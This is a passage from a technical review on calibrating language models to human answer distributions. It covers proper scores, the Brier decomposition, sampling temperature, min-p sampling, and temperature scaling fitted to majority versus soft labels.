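which is lowest when *q* is 0.7. The remaining 0.21 comes from people's disagreement, and no single probability can remove it. The log score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the answer the person chose, is also strictly proper. Its expected value exceeds the minimum by exactly the KL divergence from the human split to the model's.

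Agreement with a randomly drawn person is not a proper score. In the running case it equals 0.3 + 0.4*q*, so a model scores highest when *q* is 100%, even though the true share is 70%.

A proper score also needs a target that shows how people's answers were split. If a researcher records only the majority answer, A, everybody appears to have chosen it, and a model scores best by giving A a probability of 100%. In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) therefore score models against soft labels, which record the share of people who chose each answer.

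Even with the right target, a strictly proper score guarantees only that the true split scores best, so a score can improve without better knowledge. In the running case, the coin beats the 98/2 model on three measures where lower is better: 0.25 to 0.29 on the Brier score, 0.20 to 0.28 on total variation distance, and 0.08 to 0.58 on KL divergence, a factor of seven. KL divergence grows without limit as a model's probability for an answer that some people choose approaches zero, so a study that reports only this measure can show a very large gain from a little noise.

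### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

The Brier score has a standard decomposition that separates confidence from knowledge. It groups the questions by the probability that the model gives to A. For group *k*, *p*ₖ is that probability, *f*ₖ is the share of people who choose A, and *w*ₖ is the group's share of all answers. The share who choose A over the whole test is *f̄*.

As in the running case, the expected score within a group is (*p*ₖ − *f*ₖ)² + *f*ₖ(1 − *f*ₖ). The average of *f*ₖ(1 − *f*ₖ) equals *f̄*(1 − *f̄*) minus the variance of the *f*ₖ, as *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) shows in a step-by-step derivation. Therefore

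Brier score = Σ *w*ₖ(*p*ₖ − *f*ₖ)² − Σ *w*ₖ(*f*ₖ − *f̄*)² + *f̄*(1 − *f̄*)

The first term, reliability, measures how far the stated probabilities are from the shares they should match. Despite its name, it is an error, so lower is better. The second, resolution, measures how well the model's probabilities separate questions on which people answer differently. More resolution lowers the score. The third, uncertainty, depends only on people's answers. Bröcker (2008) proved in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* that every strictly proper score splits in this way, for any finite number of answers.

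The table applies the decomposition to four models on the test with two halves. Uncertainty is 0.25 throughout.

| Probability of A on the 65% half and the 35% half | Reliability (error) | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% and 95% | 0.2025 | 0 | 0.4525 |
| 50% and 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 95% and 5% | 0.09 | 0.0225 | 0.3175 |
| 65% and 35% | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.2275 |

Moving from the first model to the coin improves the score by 0.2025, all of it in reliability, and moving from the coin to the perfect model improves it by only another 0.0225. The coin therefore gets 90% of the possible improvement even though its answers don't depend on the questions.

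The 95%/5% model leans the same way as people on every question, but its overconfidence makes it score worse than the coin. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) gives a simple test of whether forecasts are useful: resolution should exceed the reliability error. This model fails the test until someone corrects its confidence. Mixing in an even split two thirds of the time turns its answers into 65% and 35%, which match people's exactly. The same mixing also improves the first model, but its answer becomes 65% on every question, which is still wrong on half the test because the model gave every question the same answer to begin with.

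Resolution stays the same in both cases because it depends on which questions share a probability, not on what that probability is. A uniform loss of confidence changes each group's probability but keeps the same questions together. Complete mixing is the exception because it puts every question at 50%, which reduces resolution to zero. Measured resolution can also change if the groups are coarse, such as one for all probabilities between 60% and 70%, because answers may move into a different group.

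Bröcker proved that randomly altering a set of forecasts, without further information about the questions, can't raise their resolution. Adding noise to a model's finished answers therefore never helps it tell questions apart. The proof doesn't cover attention dropout, which randomly switches off some of a model's attention weights while it answers, because the noise enters while the model is still processing the question.

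### Spread without knowledge in real models

Low resolution can distort claims about whom a model represents. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) put 25 questions from a US census survey to 43 models. How evenly people's answers split varied greatly between questions. The question about sex divides people almost in half, for example, while nearly everyone says no when asked whether they gave birth in the past year. When averaged over different orders of the options, the base models' answers were close to even on all of these questions. On average, the models were no closer to the census results than to an even split. The groups they seemed to represent best were the ones whose own answers were most evenly spread.

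Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025), in *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, show that models can do little better than a simple baseline once their overconfidence is corrected. They gave 18 models multiple-choice questions from school and language tests, and chose the temperature that brought each model closest to the students' answers. Their baseline gives the correct answer the same fixed probability on every question and divides the rest equally among the other options. Only a few very large models beat it significantly, and only on one set of reading questions. The test favoured the models because the researchers chose the temperatures on the same data they used for scoring. Correlations between a model's confidence in the correct answer and the share of students who got it right were mostly weak. On some history questions, certain models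 were more confident when the question was harder.

A model's Brier score can drop sharply even when the model can barely do the task. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) compared a temperature fitted to majority answers with one fitted to the human shares on the 2020 sentence pairs. DistilBERT, a small model, scored 0.302 with the first and 0.169 with the second. Temperature doesn't change which answer is most probable, so the model picked the majority answer about 50% of the time in both cases. Always choosing the most common of the three answers would have been right about 46% of the time. Dogah treats the results on these pairs as inconclusive about the effect of model size, because at such low accuracy a model's confidence can resemble the human split by accident.

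Matching a population's overall split is also easier than predicting who holds which view. In *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), models that stated a distribution came very close to the overall split of answers in a large US social survey. But when the researchers scored those distributions against individual respondents' answers, the models at best matched simple statistical baselines and usually did worse.

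### Which measures shrinkage moves

Shrinkage changes squared error, KL divergence, total variation distance and Euclidean distance, because they all depend on how strong the preferences are. It doesn't change the cosine between two preference vectors, which depends only on their direction. It also doesn't change rank correlation across two-answer questions, which compares the model's ranking of the questions by the probability of A with people's ranking. Uniform mixing and temperature both preserve the model's ranking, as long as some of its lean remains. Uniform mixing also leaves the Pearson correlation unchanged, but temperature can change it slightly because it shrinks some leans more than others.

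Dilution leaves the cosine unchanged only if zero means indifference. Some researchers calculate the cosine from raw probabilities, where indifference between two options is 0.5, so dilution does affect it. In the running example, the cosine between the model's (0.98, 0.02) and people's (0.70, 0.30) is 0.93. Moving the model to (0.80, 0.20) raises it to 0.99. Subtracting 0.5 from every entry first gives a cosine of 1 both before and after the move.

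Distance and correlation can rank the same predictors in opposite orders. *Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared models with 52 Koreans who said how many packs of instant noodles they would buy under 12 promotions. One baseline ignored the promotion and gave the pooled human distribution every time. The researchers scored its correlation with the human pattern as zero, yet its average distance from people's answers was 0.64 packs, compared with 1.47 for the best model. Another baseline always gave people's average purchase for the promotion in question. Its correlation was 1, but its distance was 2.67 packs because its answers had no spread.

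The promotions changed people's purchases only modestly, which made the pooled baseline hard to beat. On choice of brand, where promotions mattered more, the best model had a correlation of 0.96 and was also much closer to people than the pooled baseline. Together, these two results are better evidence of knowledge than either would be alone. *CogGym* (2026), a benchmark that compares models with people on cognitive tasks, likewise reports both kinds of measure next to scores for random answers. On its text tasks, random answers diverge from people's by 0.28, and Claude Opus 4.7's diverge by 0.10. On R², which measures how well a model tracks people's typical answers, random answers score 0.07 and Claude Opus 4.7 scores 0.55.

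When questions have three or more options, temperature can change how they rank by the probability of A, because the effect on A depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other options. Suppose a model gives three options 50%, 25% and 25% on one question, and 48%, 51% and 1% on another. A is slightly more probable on the first. At a temperature of 2, A falls to 41% on the first question but only to 46% on the second, so the order reverses and the rank correlation can change with no new knowledge. Mixing in an even split preserves the order if all questions have the same number of options. If the number varies, the order can still change, because mixing pulls A towards 50% on a two-option question and towards 20% on a five-option one.

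Noise also raises the score less when some options are unpopular. If people split 70/30 between two options and nobody chooses a third, an even split across all three is 0.37 away from their answers, further than a model that says 98%, 2% and 0%. On ordered scales, such as ratings from 1 to 5, a higher temperature also tends to pull the average answer towards the middle, according to *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026). If a model correctly puts the average near 5, raising the temperature could make its spread more human but its average wrong.

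### Why less confidence can still be worth having

A gain in reliability still has value, because people act on the probabilities that models give them. Tao and colleagues give the example of a radiologist who sees that a model is 90% confident in a diagnosis and so checks the scan less carefully. If the model's 90% should be 60%, correcting it could prevent harm even though the model reads scans no better than before. Bröcker argues that reliability and resolution are both desirable in their own right, whichever score is used.

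To see the benefit in the example with two halves, suppose a caterer uses the model to order 100 meals for each of many events, and either 65 or 35 guests at each event want dish A. If the caterer follows the 95% model and orders 95 portions of A, an average of 45 guests per event get the wrong dish. Ordering 50 portions of A cuts this to 15. That is a large practical improvement, but the caterer still doesn't know which events need more of dish A, and could have ordered 50 of each dish without a model. Avoiding the remaining 15 mistakes would require a model that can tell the events apart.

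Someone who sees only a single answer, and not the probabilities, doesn't get even that benefit. In the same example, an answer drawn from the 95% model matches a randomly chosen person's answer 63.5% of the time on one half of the test and 36.5% on the other, which averages to 50%, the same as the coin.

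## What raising the sampling temperature does

Raising the temperature is the simplest way to make a model's answers more random, because it only requires changing one number. A higher temperature makes the probabilities of the possible answers more even without changing their order, which often brings the spread of answers closer to people's. But it has little effect when one answer already has nearly all the probability, and it makes nonsense more likely, especially in long answers.

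### How temperature changes a preference

Dividing one answer's softmax probability at temperature *T* by the other's cancels the total that they share, which leaves

*p*ᴀ / *p*ʙ = exp((*z*ᴀ − *z*ʙ) / *T*)

The odds of A over B at temperature *T* are the odds at temperature 1 raised to the power 1/*T*. A temperature of 2 takes the square root of the odds, and a temperature of 4 takes the fourth root. In the running example, the model's odds fall from 49 to 1 at temperature 1 to 7 to 1 at temperature 2 and about 2.6 to 1 at temperature 4. The table gives these results as probabilities of A, along with the probabilities for a weaker and a much stronger preference.

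| Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 | Temperature 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 60.4% | 55.3% |
| 98% | 87.5% | 72.6% |
| 99.9999% | 99.9% | 96.9% |

A model that gives A a probability of 99.9999% has odds of about a million to one. At a temperature of 2 the odds are still about a thousand to one, so 20 sampled answers will all be A about 98% of the time. In a handful of answers at temperature 1, this model looks much the same as one that gives A 98%, but raising the temperature changes the second model's answers far more.

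No temperature can reverse a preference, because any root of a number above 1 is also above 1.

A higher temperature adds no information, but it can reveal information that a small sample would miss. At a temperature of 4, the 98% model returns B 27% of the time and the 99.9999% model returns it 3% of the time. If these are one model's preferences on two questions, and people disagree about the first and agree about the second, the model's answers now vary mostly on the question that divides people. If people disagree about the second question instead, the same temperature adds most of its variety to the question they agree on.

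### Unlikely tokens and longer answers

The calculation for two answers leaves out the rest of the vocabulary. Suppose that 100,000 other tokens each have a probability of one in a billion, or 0.01% in total. Each remains very unlikely at higher temperatures, but by our arithmetic they together take about 9% of the probability at a temperature of 1.5 and 74% at a temperature of 2. At a temperature of 2, a researcher who discards the invalid replies would still find A and B in the ratio 87.5 to 12.5, but would lose about three quarters of the replies.

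Longer answers are more likely to contain a token that makes no sense. If 1% of tokens made no sense, only about 5% of 300-token answers would be free of them. An early mistake can also make later tokens less predictable, because they depend on it.

Raising the temperature can change which answer a model gives most often when an answer has several possible wordings. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a model gives answer A in one wording, with a probability of 55%, and answer B in three wordings, with a probability of 15% each. At a temperature of 2, A's wording is still the most probable single wording, but B becomes the majority answer, with a total probability of 61%, only because it has more wordings.

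### A model that hardly responds

Brousse and Radpour (2026), in *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models*, found a case close to the last row of the table. They wrote 60 sentences about people's abilities, such as baking a cake, half with "even" and half with "only". "Even Mike can bake a cake" implies that baking one is easy or that Mike is a poor cook, while "Only Mike can bake a cake" implies that he is good at it. They asked 108 people and Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to rate each person's ability from 1 to 5. They asked the model 20 times per sentence, at a temperature of 1, for each of four layouts of the rating scale.

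People gave the "even" sentences an average rating of 2.07 and the "only" sentences 4.31. The model's averages were 1.41 and 5.00. Like people, it rated the "only" sentences higher, but it gave every one of them the top rating every time. Brousse and Radpour repeated some of the sentences at temperatures from 0 to 2, and the ratings hardly changed. They explain that temperature can only spread out the probabilities the model already has, so a model with nearly all its probability on one rating will keep returning that rating.

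They also object to treating repeated runs of one model as if they were many people. People rate the sentences differently because they interpret them differently, whereas the model's ratings vary, if at all, around one fixed judgement. The study had no control for diluted confidence, but it didn't need one because raising the temperature produced no gain to explain.

### Closer to people in business experiments

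Higher temperatures have had a much larger effect on numerical decisions. In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025) gave models the tasks from nine published experiments in operations management, the study of how businesses handle things like stock and supply chains. In one experiment, people decide how much of a product to order before knowing how many customers will want it. People's orders covered a wide range, while even strong models kept choosing the same few quantities.

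The researchers measured the gap with the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance answers would have to move along the scale for the model's distribution to match people's. They ran Qwen-32B, an open model from Alibaba, at nine temperatures from 0.5 to 4.0. At each temperature they tried 16 settings for excluding unlikely tokens, including one that excluded none. The whole test took more than four million calls to the model. Higher temperatures generally widened the spread of responses and reduced the distance.

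The best settings for each experiment reduced the distance by 12% to 76% compared with the default settings, and by 4% to 51% for the smaller Qwen-7B. These are best cases, because the researchers chose the settings using the same human data they measured the distance against. The best temperature also varied between experiments. Qwen-32B needed a temperature of 3.0 to come as close to people as the larger Qwen-72B did in an experiment on pricing contracts, but 3.5 or 4.0 in an auction experiment.

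Above a temperature of 1.5, the share of runs that produced usable numbers often fell sharply. Zhang and colleagues allowed three attempts at each answer and excluded any run that still failed from their comparison. In one inventory experiment, every setting at temperatures of 3.5 and 4.0 had at least one failed run out of three. In separate tests with Llama 3.3 70B, a high temperature sometimes produced extreme numbers that made the model's answers very different from people's.

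One could control for diluted confidence by adding a similar amount of spread without using the model's scores, for example by mixing in random numbers from the allowed range, and checking whether temperature does better. The main paper reports no such control. It compares the model's distance from people with the distance between groups of people tested at different sites. This shows how close a good match would be, but not how much of the gain would have come from adding spread of any kind. The control matters because the main problem to begin with was too little spread, which accounted for more than 70% of the distance for Llama 3.3 70B in four of the nine experiments.

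There is some evidence that the answers still depended on the situation at high temperatures and weren't pure noise. Each original experiment tested a hypothesis, such as whether people order more stock when they pay for it themselves. In most of the experiments, the completed runs reproduced the human result about as often at high temperatures as at low ones. In an experiment where customers judge a product by how long they have to wait for it, Qwen-32B reproduced the human result only at higher temperatures. But shrinkage also makes an effect smaller without changing its direction, so these results don't show that the model contains information about how widely people's decisions vary.

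### Closer to people in an opinion survey

In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) tested temperature on 193 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of social and political attitudes. They compared two ways of making Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, answer as a member of a particular group, such as Germans or conservatives. One was a persona prompt, which tells the model whom to imitate. The other was OpinionGPT, a set of Phi-3 versions that other researchers had trained, each on one group's Reddit posts. The main experiment drew 500 answers to each question at a temperature of 0.9.

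The table shows how far each method was from the survey results, on a scale from 0 to 1, and how much its answers varied.

| Temperature | OpinionGPT: distance | OpinionGPT: variance | Persona prompt: distance | Persona prompt: variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.223 | 0.104 | 0.235 | 0.068 |
| 0.8 | 0.205 | 0.108 | 0.224 | 0.073 |
| 1.0 | 0.192 | 0.112 | 0.213 | 0.078 |

The distance fell by 14% for OpinionGPT and by 9% for the persona prompt. The persona-prompted model's answers were still too uniform at the highest temperature, 0.9, where it gave the same answer all 500 times on 6 to 17 questions, depending on the group.

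OpinionGPT's answers often varied more than people's at a temperature of 0.9, yet their distance from people's answers kept falling as the temperature rose to 1.0. The added variety can't have helped simply by matching the amount of human disagreement. More likely, the model favoured the wrong answers on many questions, and spreading its probability more evenly across the options made those errors smaller.

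The gains were also small compared with the effect of reversing the order of the options, which shifted the models' average answers by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Invalid replies became much more common as the temperature rose, especially for OpinionGPT, so Williams and colleagues settled on 0.9 as a compromise. At that temperature, between 5.5% and 14.4% of OpinionGPT's replies were invalid, depending on the group, compared with 5.1% to 6.2% for the persona prompt. Among people, the share who gave no valid answer was never above 2.8%.

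The study's temperature test had no control for diluted confidence. The study did use a random baseline for a different measure, which compares how the questions on which groups differ go together in the model's answers and in people's. Randomly shuffled survey data scored about 0 on this measure, and one half of the survey respondents scored 0.999 against the other half. At a temperature of 0.9, OpinionGPT scored 0.09 and the persona prompt scored 0.16. Both methods came fairly close to people on single questions but missed most of the pattern across questions.

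### Whether variety appears where people disagree

A gain in the average match would be more convincing if the model's answers also varied most on the questions that divide people. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured both. It used 2,000 Reddit comments that three to five people had each labelled with emotions such as joy or annoyance, and 2,000 sentences that people had rated for emotional tone. Four models labelled every text ten times at each of four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0), for a total of 640,000 responses.

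For the Reddit comments, the researchers measured the gap between the models' labels and people's with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. They also calculated the entropy of each comment's labels and used a rank correlation to check whether the comments with high entropy among people also had high entropy in the model. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the two orders matched exactly, and 0 that they were unrelated.

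| Model | Divergence at 0 | Divergence at 1.0 | Entropy correlation at 0 | Entropy correlation at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.575 | 0.554 | 0.216 | 0.209 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.624 | 0.576 | 0.146 | 0.207 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.636 | 0.568 | 0.161 | 0.203 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.547 | 0.454 | 0.114 | 0.210 |

The divergence between the models' answers and people's fell with every increase in temperature for all four models. The correlation between the variety in a model's answers and human disagreement rose for three of them, so a temperature of 0 had probably hidden some real information about which comments were ambiguous. For GPT-5.4-mini, the divergence fell slightly but the correlation did not improve, as would happen if the higher temperature had only diluted the model's confidence.

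Most of that information appeared at low temperatures. Qwen3-8B's correlation reached 0.209 at a temperature of 0.3 and stayed there at higher temperatures, while its divergence kept falling. Between temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0, Llama's divergence fell from 0.592 to 0.568 even though its correlation dropped from 0.222 to 0.203. Judged by divergence alone, this last step would have looked like another improvement.

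All the correlations were weak, perhaps partly because judgements from three to five people give only a rough measure of a comment's ambiguity. But a much smaller model trained on the same collection of comments reached a correlation of 0.471. The study did not directly control for diluted confidence. The entropy correlation is a partial check, because adding the same randomness to the answers for every comment would not help a model identify which comments people disagree about.

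Inoshita and colleagues warn against treating variation in the model's answers as human disagreement. People disagree about emotions because they differ in perception, background and understanding of the context, whereas temperature only changes the entropy of one model's output. The researchers sampled answers to estimate the model's own probabilities and did not claim that sampling simulates a group of people.

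They also found that the model with the best average score, Qwen3-8B, got it partly by avoiding extreme answers. It chose "neutral" more often than people did and made few large errors. On the second set of texts, where people rated from 1 to 5 how pleasant, exciting and controlling each sentence felt, it had the lowest average error of the four models. But its ratings clustered around the middle, with a standard deviation of 0.24 to 0.34, compared with 0.48 to 0.68 for people. GPT-5.4-mini had a larger error, but its ratings of pleasantness correlated more strongly with people's (0.67, compared with 0.49 for Qwen3-8B).

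### High temperatures in creative writing

In creative writing there is usually no split in human judgement to match, and people want variety for its own sake. The main risk is that the text stops making sense. Parupudi, Ponnada and colleagues (2026), in *Before and After Temperature*, had Llama 3.1 8B answer 500 creative prompts at temperatures of 0.3, 0.8 and 1.5, with up to 300 tokens per answer. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro then ranked the three answers to each prompt by creativity, with instructions to penalise incoherence. GPT-4o ranked the answer generated at 1.5 last on 499 prompts, and Gemini ranked it last on all 500.

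Three of the paper's co-authors ranked the answers to 150 of the prompts without knowing the temperatures, and they too ranked the answers at 1.5 last almost every time. They weren't typical readers, because they had worked on the paper and followed the same instruction about incoherence. Their rankings of 0.3 and 0.8 were almost tied, which suggests that a moderate rise in temperature had little effect on quality.

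The researchers also recorded the model's probabilities as it wrote. At a temperature of 0.8, the model drew a token from outside its 200 most probable ones at fewer than 1 in 1,000 positions. At 1.5, it did so at 88% of positions. The researchers estimated that about 13% of the probability moved to tokens outside the originally plausible set, but they calculated this almost entirely from the 200 most probable tokens, so the true figure must have been much larger. The study did not compare answers with a human distribution, so a control for diluted confidence would not have applied.

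### The dispute over min-p

A common remedy for incoherence is to exclude unlikely tokens before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps the *k* most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability reaches *p*. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen et al., 2024) proposed min-p sampling, which keeps every token whose probability is at least a chosen fraction of the most probable token's.

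The earlier example with 100,000 unlikely tokens shows why min-p is appealing. At a temperature of 2, A has 23% of the probability and B has 3.3%, while the unlikely tokens share the rest. Top-p with a threshold of 90% would keep A, B and most of the unlikely tokens. Min-p with a fraction of 0.1 would keep only tokens above 2.3%, leaving A and B in the ratio 87.5 to 12.5.

The result depends on whether the software applies min-p before or after temperature. Min-p is meant to remove nonsense, but it can also remove a minority opinion. If it is applied first, at temperature 1, the cutoff is 9.8%. B has only 2%, so min-p removes it, and the model then answers A every time at any temperature.

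Nguyen and colleagues claimed that min-p improves the quality and variety of text, especially at high temperatures, and that human raters clearly preferred it. The raters scored stories written with min-p and top-p at temperatures of 1, 2 and 3. The paper reported that min-p scored higher in all settings and that the difference was statistically significant.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, re-analysed the published data and disagreed. They found that the original paper had left out a third of the raters' scores, those for plain sampling, which excludes no tokens. The original analysis had also pooled all the settings into one test, including some that used top-p with a threshold of only 10%. That threshold leaves very few tokens to choose from, which lowered top-p's scores.

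The critics instead ran 12 tests on the settings meant to produce varied text, comparing min-p with each rival on quality and on variety at each temperature. Min-p did significantly better in five of them. After a correction for running many tests at once, the only significant advantage left was that min-p's text had higher quality than plain sampling's at a temperature of 3. An advantage is easiest to explain there, because plain sampling at that temperature can draw from almost the whole vocabulary. The critics also read the raters' written comments and counted more people who preferred plain sampling than who preferred min-p.

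Nguyen and colleagues responded by adding the missing scores to the final version of their paper and running a second human study. They changed the raters, stories, scoring guide and settings, and this time applied temperature before excluding tokens. Min-p again scored higher than the other methods under some high-temperature conditions. But Schaeffer and colleagues point out that min-p's quality and variety scores were lower there than at a lower temperature, so a writer who wanted the best text would have no reason to use those conditions. They also report an apparent error in the new results, an average of 7.80 that should be 5.80.

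The critics also disputed Nguyen and colleagues' report that min-p gave better results on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They tested 18 models at 31 temperatures and tried the same number of settings for each sampling method. According to a blog post by Schaeffer (2025), the choice of method made little difference for 15 models, and top-p did better for the other three. When Nguyen and colleagues objected to the format of the prompts, the critics repeated the test, and min-p did better for two models. In a separate comparison that used a model as the judge, Nguyen and colleagues had tried about twice as many settings for min-p as for top-p, and about ten times as many as for plain sampling.

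This account of the exchange comes mainly from the critics. Their evidence suggests that min-p can keep text readable at temperatures where plain sampling fails, but doesn't produce better text than ordinary methods at sensible temperatures. Neither human study compared the text with a distribution of human answers, so neither needed a control for diluted confidence. The useful comparison was with plain sampling at a lower temperature, and min-p showed no clear advantage over it.

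Ding, Li and Garces Arias (2026), in *Min-k Sampling*, choose the cutoff by looking for a sharp drop in the model's raw scores. They report better text than other methods, even at extreme temperatures, in tests that included human evaluation. They also prove that temperature doesn't affect which tokens their method keeps. This is a drawback for matching human opinion, because if the cutoff excludes the minority's answer at temperature 1, no higher temperature can bring that answer back.

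## Fitting the randomness to human answers

A developer can choose a temperature by collecting questions that people have already answered, trying different temperatures and keeping the one that fits the answers best. If the data include only the majority answer to each question, the chosen temperature leaves the model too confident wherever people disagree. If the data include how people's answers split, the model's average confidence comes out about right, but a single temperature still adds uncertainty to every question, including those on which people agree. To vary the uncertainty by question, the developer needs to train the model further on human answers or use a model that can output the split when prompted.

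### Fitting to majority answers

Temperature scaling is the standard way to correct an overconfident model. The developer sets some labelled questions aside and finds the temperature that minimises the average of

−ln *q*ᵢ(*y*ᵢ)

where *y*ᵢ is the majority's answer to question *i* and *q*ᵢ(*y*ᵢ) is the probability the model gives it at that temperature. Nothing else in the model changes.

Suppose there are 100 questions like the running case, where 70% of people choose the majority answer and the model assigns 98% probability to its top answer. Each question is labelled with only the majority answer, so the labels leave out the other 30% of people. If the model's top answer always matches the majority's, the penalty keeps falling as the model's confidence approaches 100%. The best temperature is then as close to zero as the software allows, which makes an overconfident model even more overconfident.

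Only the model's mistakes raise the temperature. If its top answer matches the majority's on 90 of the 100 questions, the best-fitting confidence is 90%, which requires a temperature of about 1.8. But on average only 66% of people choose the model's top answer (70% on those 90 questions and 30% on the other ten). The method measures how often the model picks the majority answer, not how many people agree with it.

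Tao and colleagues built an artificial example of this failure. They generated points in three clusters and trained a small network to label them. Everyone agrees on the label in the two outer clusters. In the middle one, 70% of people would choose one label and 30% another, so the majority label is always the same. The researchers measured calibration error by grouping predictions by confidence and averaging the gap between each group's confidence and its accuracy. Temperature scaling fitted to majority labels cut this error from 3.25% to 1.11% when they scored predictions against the majority label, but raised it from 6.26% to 9.64% when they scored them against labels drawn from the true split.

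The fitted temperature was 0.62, so the correction had made the network more confident. Two other standard corrections left almost the same error against the true split, 9.70% and 9.65%, and in all three cases most of the error came from the middle cluster. If the clusters are equal in size, a network that was completely certain everywhere would have an error of about 10%, so the corrected network's predictions barely reflected the disagreement. A developer who checked only against majority labels would have seen an improvement with each correction.

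### Fitting to the split

The remedy is to keep the same single temperature and change the target. With soft labels, the developer minimises

−(1/*n*) Σᵢ Σₖ *p*ᵢₖ ln *q*ᵢₖ

where *n* is the number of questions, *p*ᵢₖ is the share of people who choose answer *k* to question *i*, and *q*ᵢₖ is the model's probability for it. This is the average log score, which, as explained earlier, exceeds its minimum by the KL divergence from the human split to the model's. The best temperature is therefore the one that brings the model closest to that split by this measure. In the example with 100 questions, the best confidence is now 70% if the model always picks the majority answer, at a temperature of 4.6, and 66% if it picks it 90 times, at a temperature of 5.9.

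On real data, fitting to majority labels and fitting to human splits also give quite different temperatures. Tao and colleagues used small photographs, each labelled by about 51 people. For one image classifier, the best temperature was 2.03 with majority labels and 3.18 with human splits. The calibration error against people's labels was 4.97% before any correction, 4.29% at the lower temperature and 1.51% at the higher one. For RoBERTa-Large, a small language model tested on the 2020 sentence pairs, the corresponding errors were 27.8%, 10.6% and 3.2%. Fitting to majority labels removed most of that model's error because it was so overconfident to begin with.

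Tao and colleagues found that one person's answer per question was enough to fit the temperature. With a single randomly chosen label for each photograph, the calibration error was 1.53%, compared with 1.51% for the full splits. The difference was at most 0.6 percentage points across all eight combinations of model and dataset, though two of the four datasets used simulated annotators. One person's answer is a very poor estimate of the split on that question, but the developer is estimating only one number, the temperature, from thousands of questions, so the errors average out. A majority vote needs several people per question and gives a worse temperature, because it always discards the minority answers that single labels include about as often as they occur.

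In a single-author preprint on small models, Dogah compared the two targets in nine configurations: three image classifiers on the photographs, and three language models on each of two sets of sentence pairs. In all nine, the temperature fitted to human splits was higher than the one fitted to the other target, by a factor of 1.26 to 3.48, and gave a better Brier score against those splits. The average improvement was 0.003 for images and 0.079 for language. Fitting to human splits also gave a better score in all nine configurations when Dogah replaced temperature with isotonic regression, a more flexible correction that fits a rising step function to the model's probabilities.

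The sign of these gaps is weak evidence, because Dogah used half of the test questions to choose the second temperature, and chose it to minimise the same score that defines the gap. The first temperature came from separate validation data, so part of the gap may reflect a difference between the questions rather than the labels. The size of the gaps is more informative, but the largest, 0.074 to 0.134, come from the pairs on which the models picked the majority answer only 50% to 53% of the time. At such low accuracy, a model can resemble the human split by accident.

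A method can also lower calibration error without using any information about human disagreement. Tao and colleagues tested one that takes the model's average uncertainty about the majority answer, mixes a matching amount of an even split into every label, and fits the temperature to the result. RoBERTa-Large's error fell to 4.2%, not far from the 3.2% it reached with real human splits. For DeBERTa-v3, a second language model, the error was 2.7%, better than the 3.5% with human splits. A method that treats every question as equally divisive can therefore do about as well on this measure as one that uses the human splits. The drop is a gain in reliability, as defined in the earlier decomposition, and does not show whether the model can identify where people disagree.

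### What a single temperature can't do

The soft-label objective has one free number, so it can satisfy only one condition. Take questions with two possible answers, and let *g*ᵢ be the gap between the model's two scores on question *i*. Setting the derivative with respect to the temperature to zero gives

Σᵢ *g*ᵢ(*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ) = 0

where *p*ᵢ is now the share of people who choose the model's top answer and *q*ᵢ is the probability the model gives it. The best temperature makes the model's confidence right on a weighted average over all questions. It can be too high on half of them and too low on the rest.

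Suppose a model gives its top answer a probability of 98% on each of two questions. People split 70/30 on the first and 98/2 on the second. The best single temperature is about 2.3, which lowers the model's probability to 84% on both. The average KL divergence falls from 0.29 to 0.09, a large gain by that measure, but the average total variation distance stays at 0.14. It falls from 0.28 to 0.14 on the first question and rises from 0 to 0.14 on the second, where the model already matched people's answers.

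A single global temperature works much better if the model's scores already reflect how much people disagree, as in the earlier example with 98% and 99.9999%. If the scores lack that information, one temperature may not be enough.

Even when the information is there, the required temperature may be too high to use. Jang and colleagues found prompts on which GPT-4o's top two scores differed by more than 14. Turning such a gap into a 70/30 split would take a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI's interface allows at most 2.

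Tao and colleagues tested a method that gives each question its own temperature, predicted from four features of the model's scores, such as the gap between the top two answers. The method still learned from majority labels, and it didn't beat a single temperature in any of the eight settings. On DeBERTa-v3 its error was 13.1%, compared with 11.6% for the single temperature. The researchers say this is because a model's own uncertainty is only weakly related to disagreement among people. The experiment shows that a separate temperature for each question doesn't make up for learning from majority labels, but it leaves open how well the method would do if it learned from how people's answers split.

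### Training on human splits

A developer can also use the soft-label objective to adjust the model's weights, which can change how the model ranks the answers and how its uncertainty varies between questions. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) compared this with temperature on Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, using 1,506 questions from Pew opinion surveys. Jo trained the model on 70% of the questions and measured the Wasserstein distance between its answers and the human answers.

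| Method | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0.22 |
| One temperature for all questions | 0.17 |
| Best temperature for each question | 0.11 |
| Trained on human splits, new questions | 0.13 |

The third row shows roughly the best that temperature could do. It isn't a usable method, because choosing each question's temperature required knowing how people had answered it. The remaining distance of 0.11 comes largely from questions where the model ranks the answers in the wrong order, which no temperature can fix. The trained model came close to 0.11 on questions it had never seen. Its distance on the training questions was almost the same, at 0.12, so it hadn't simply memorised the answers.

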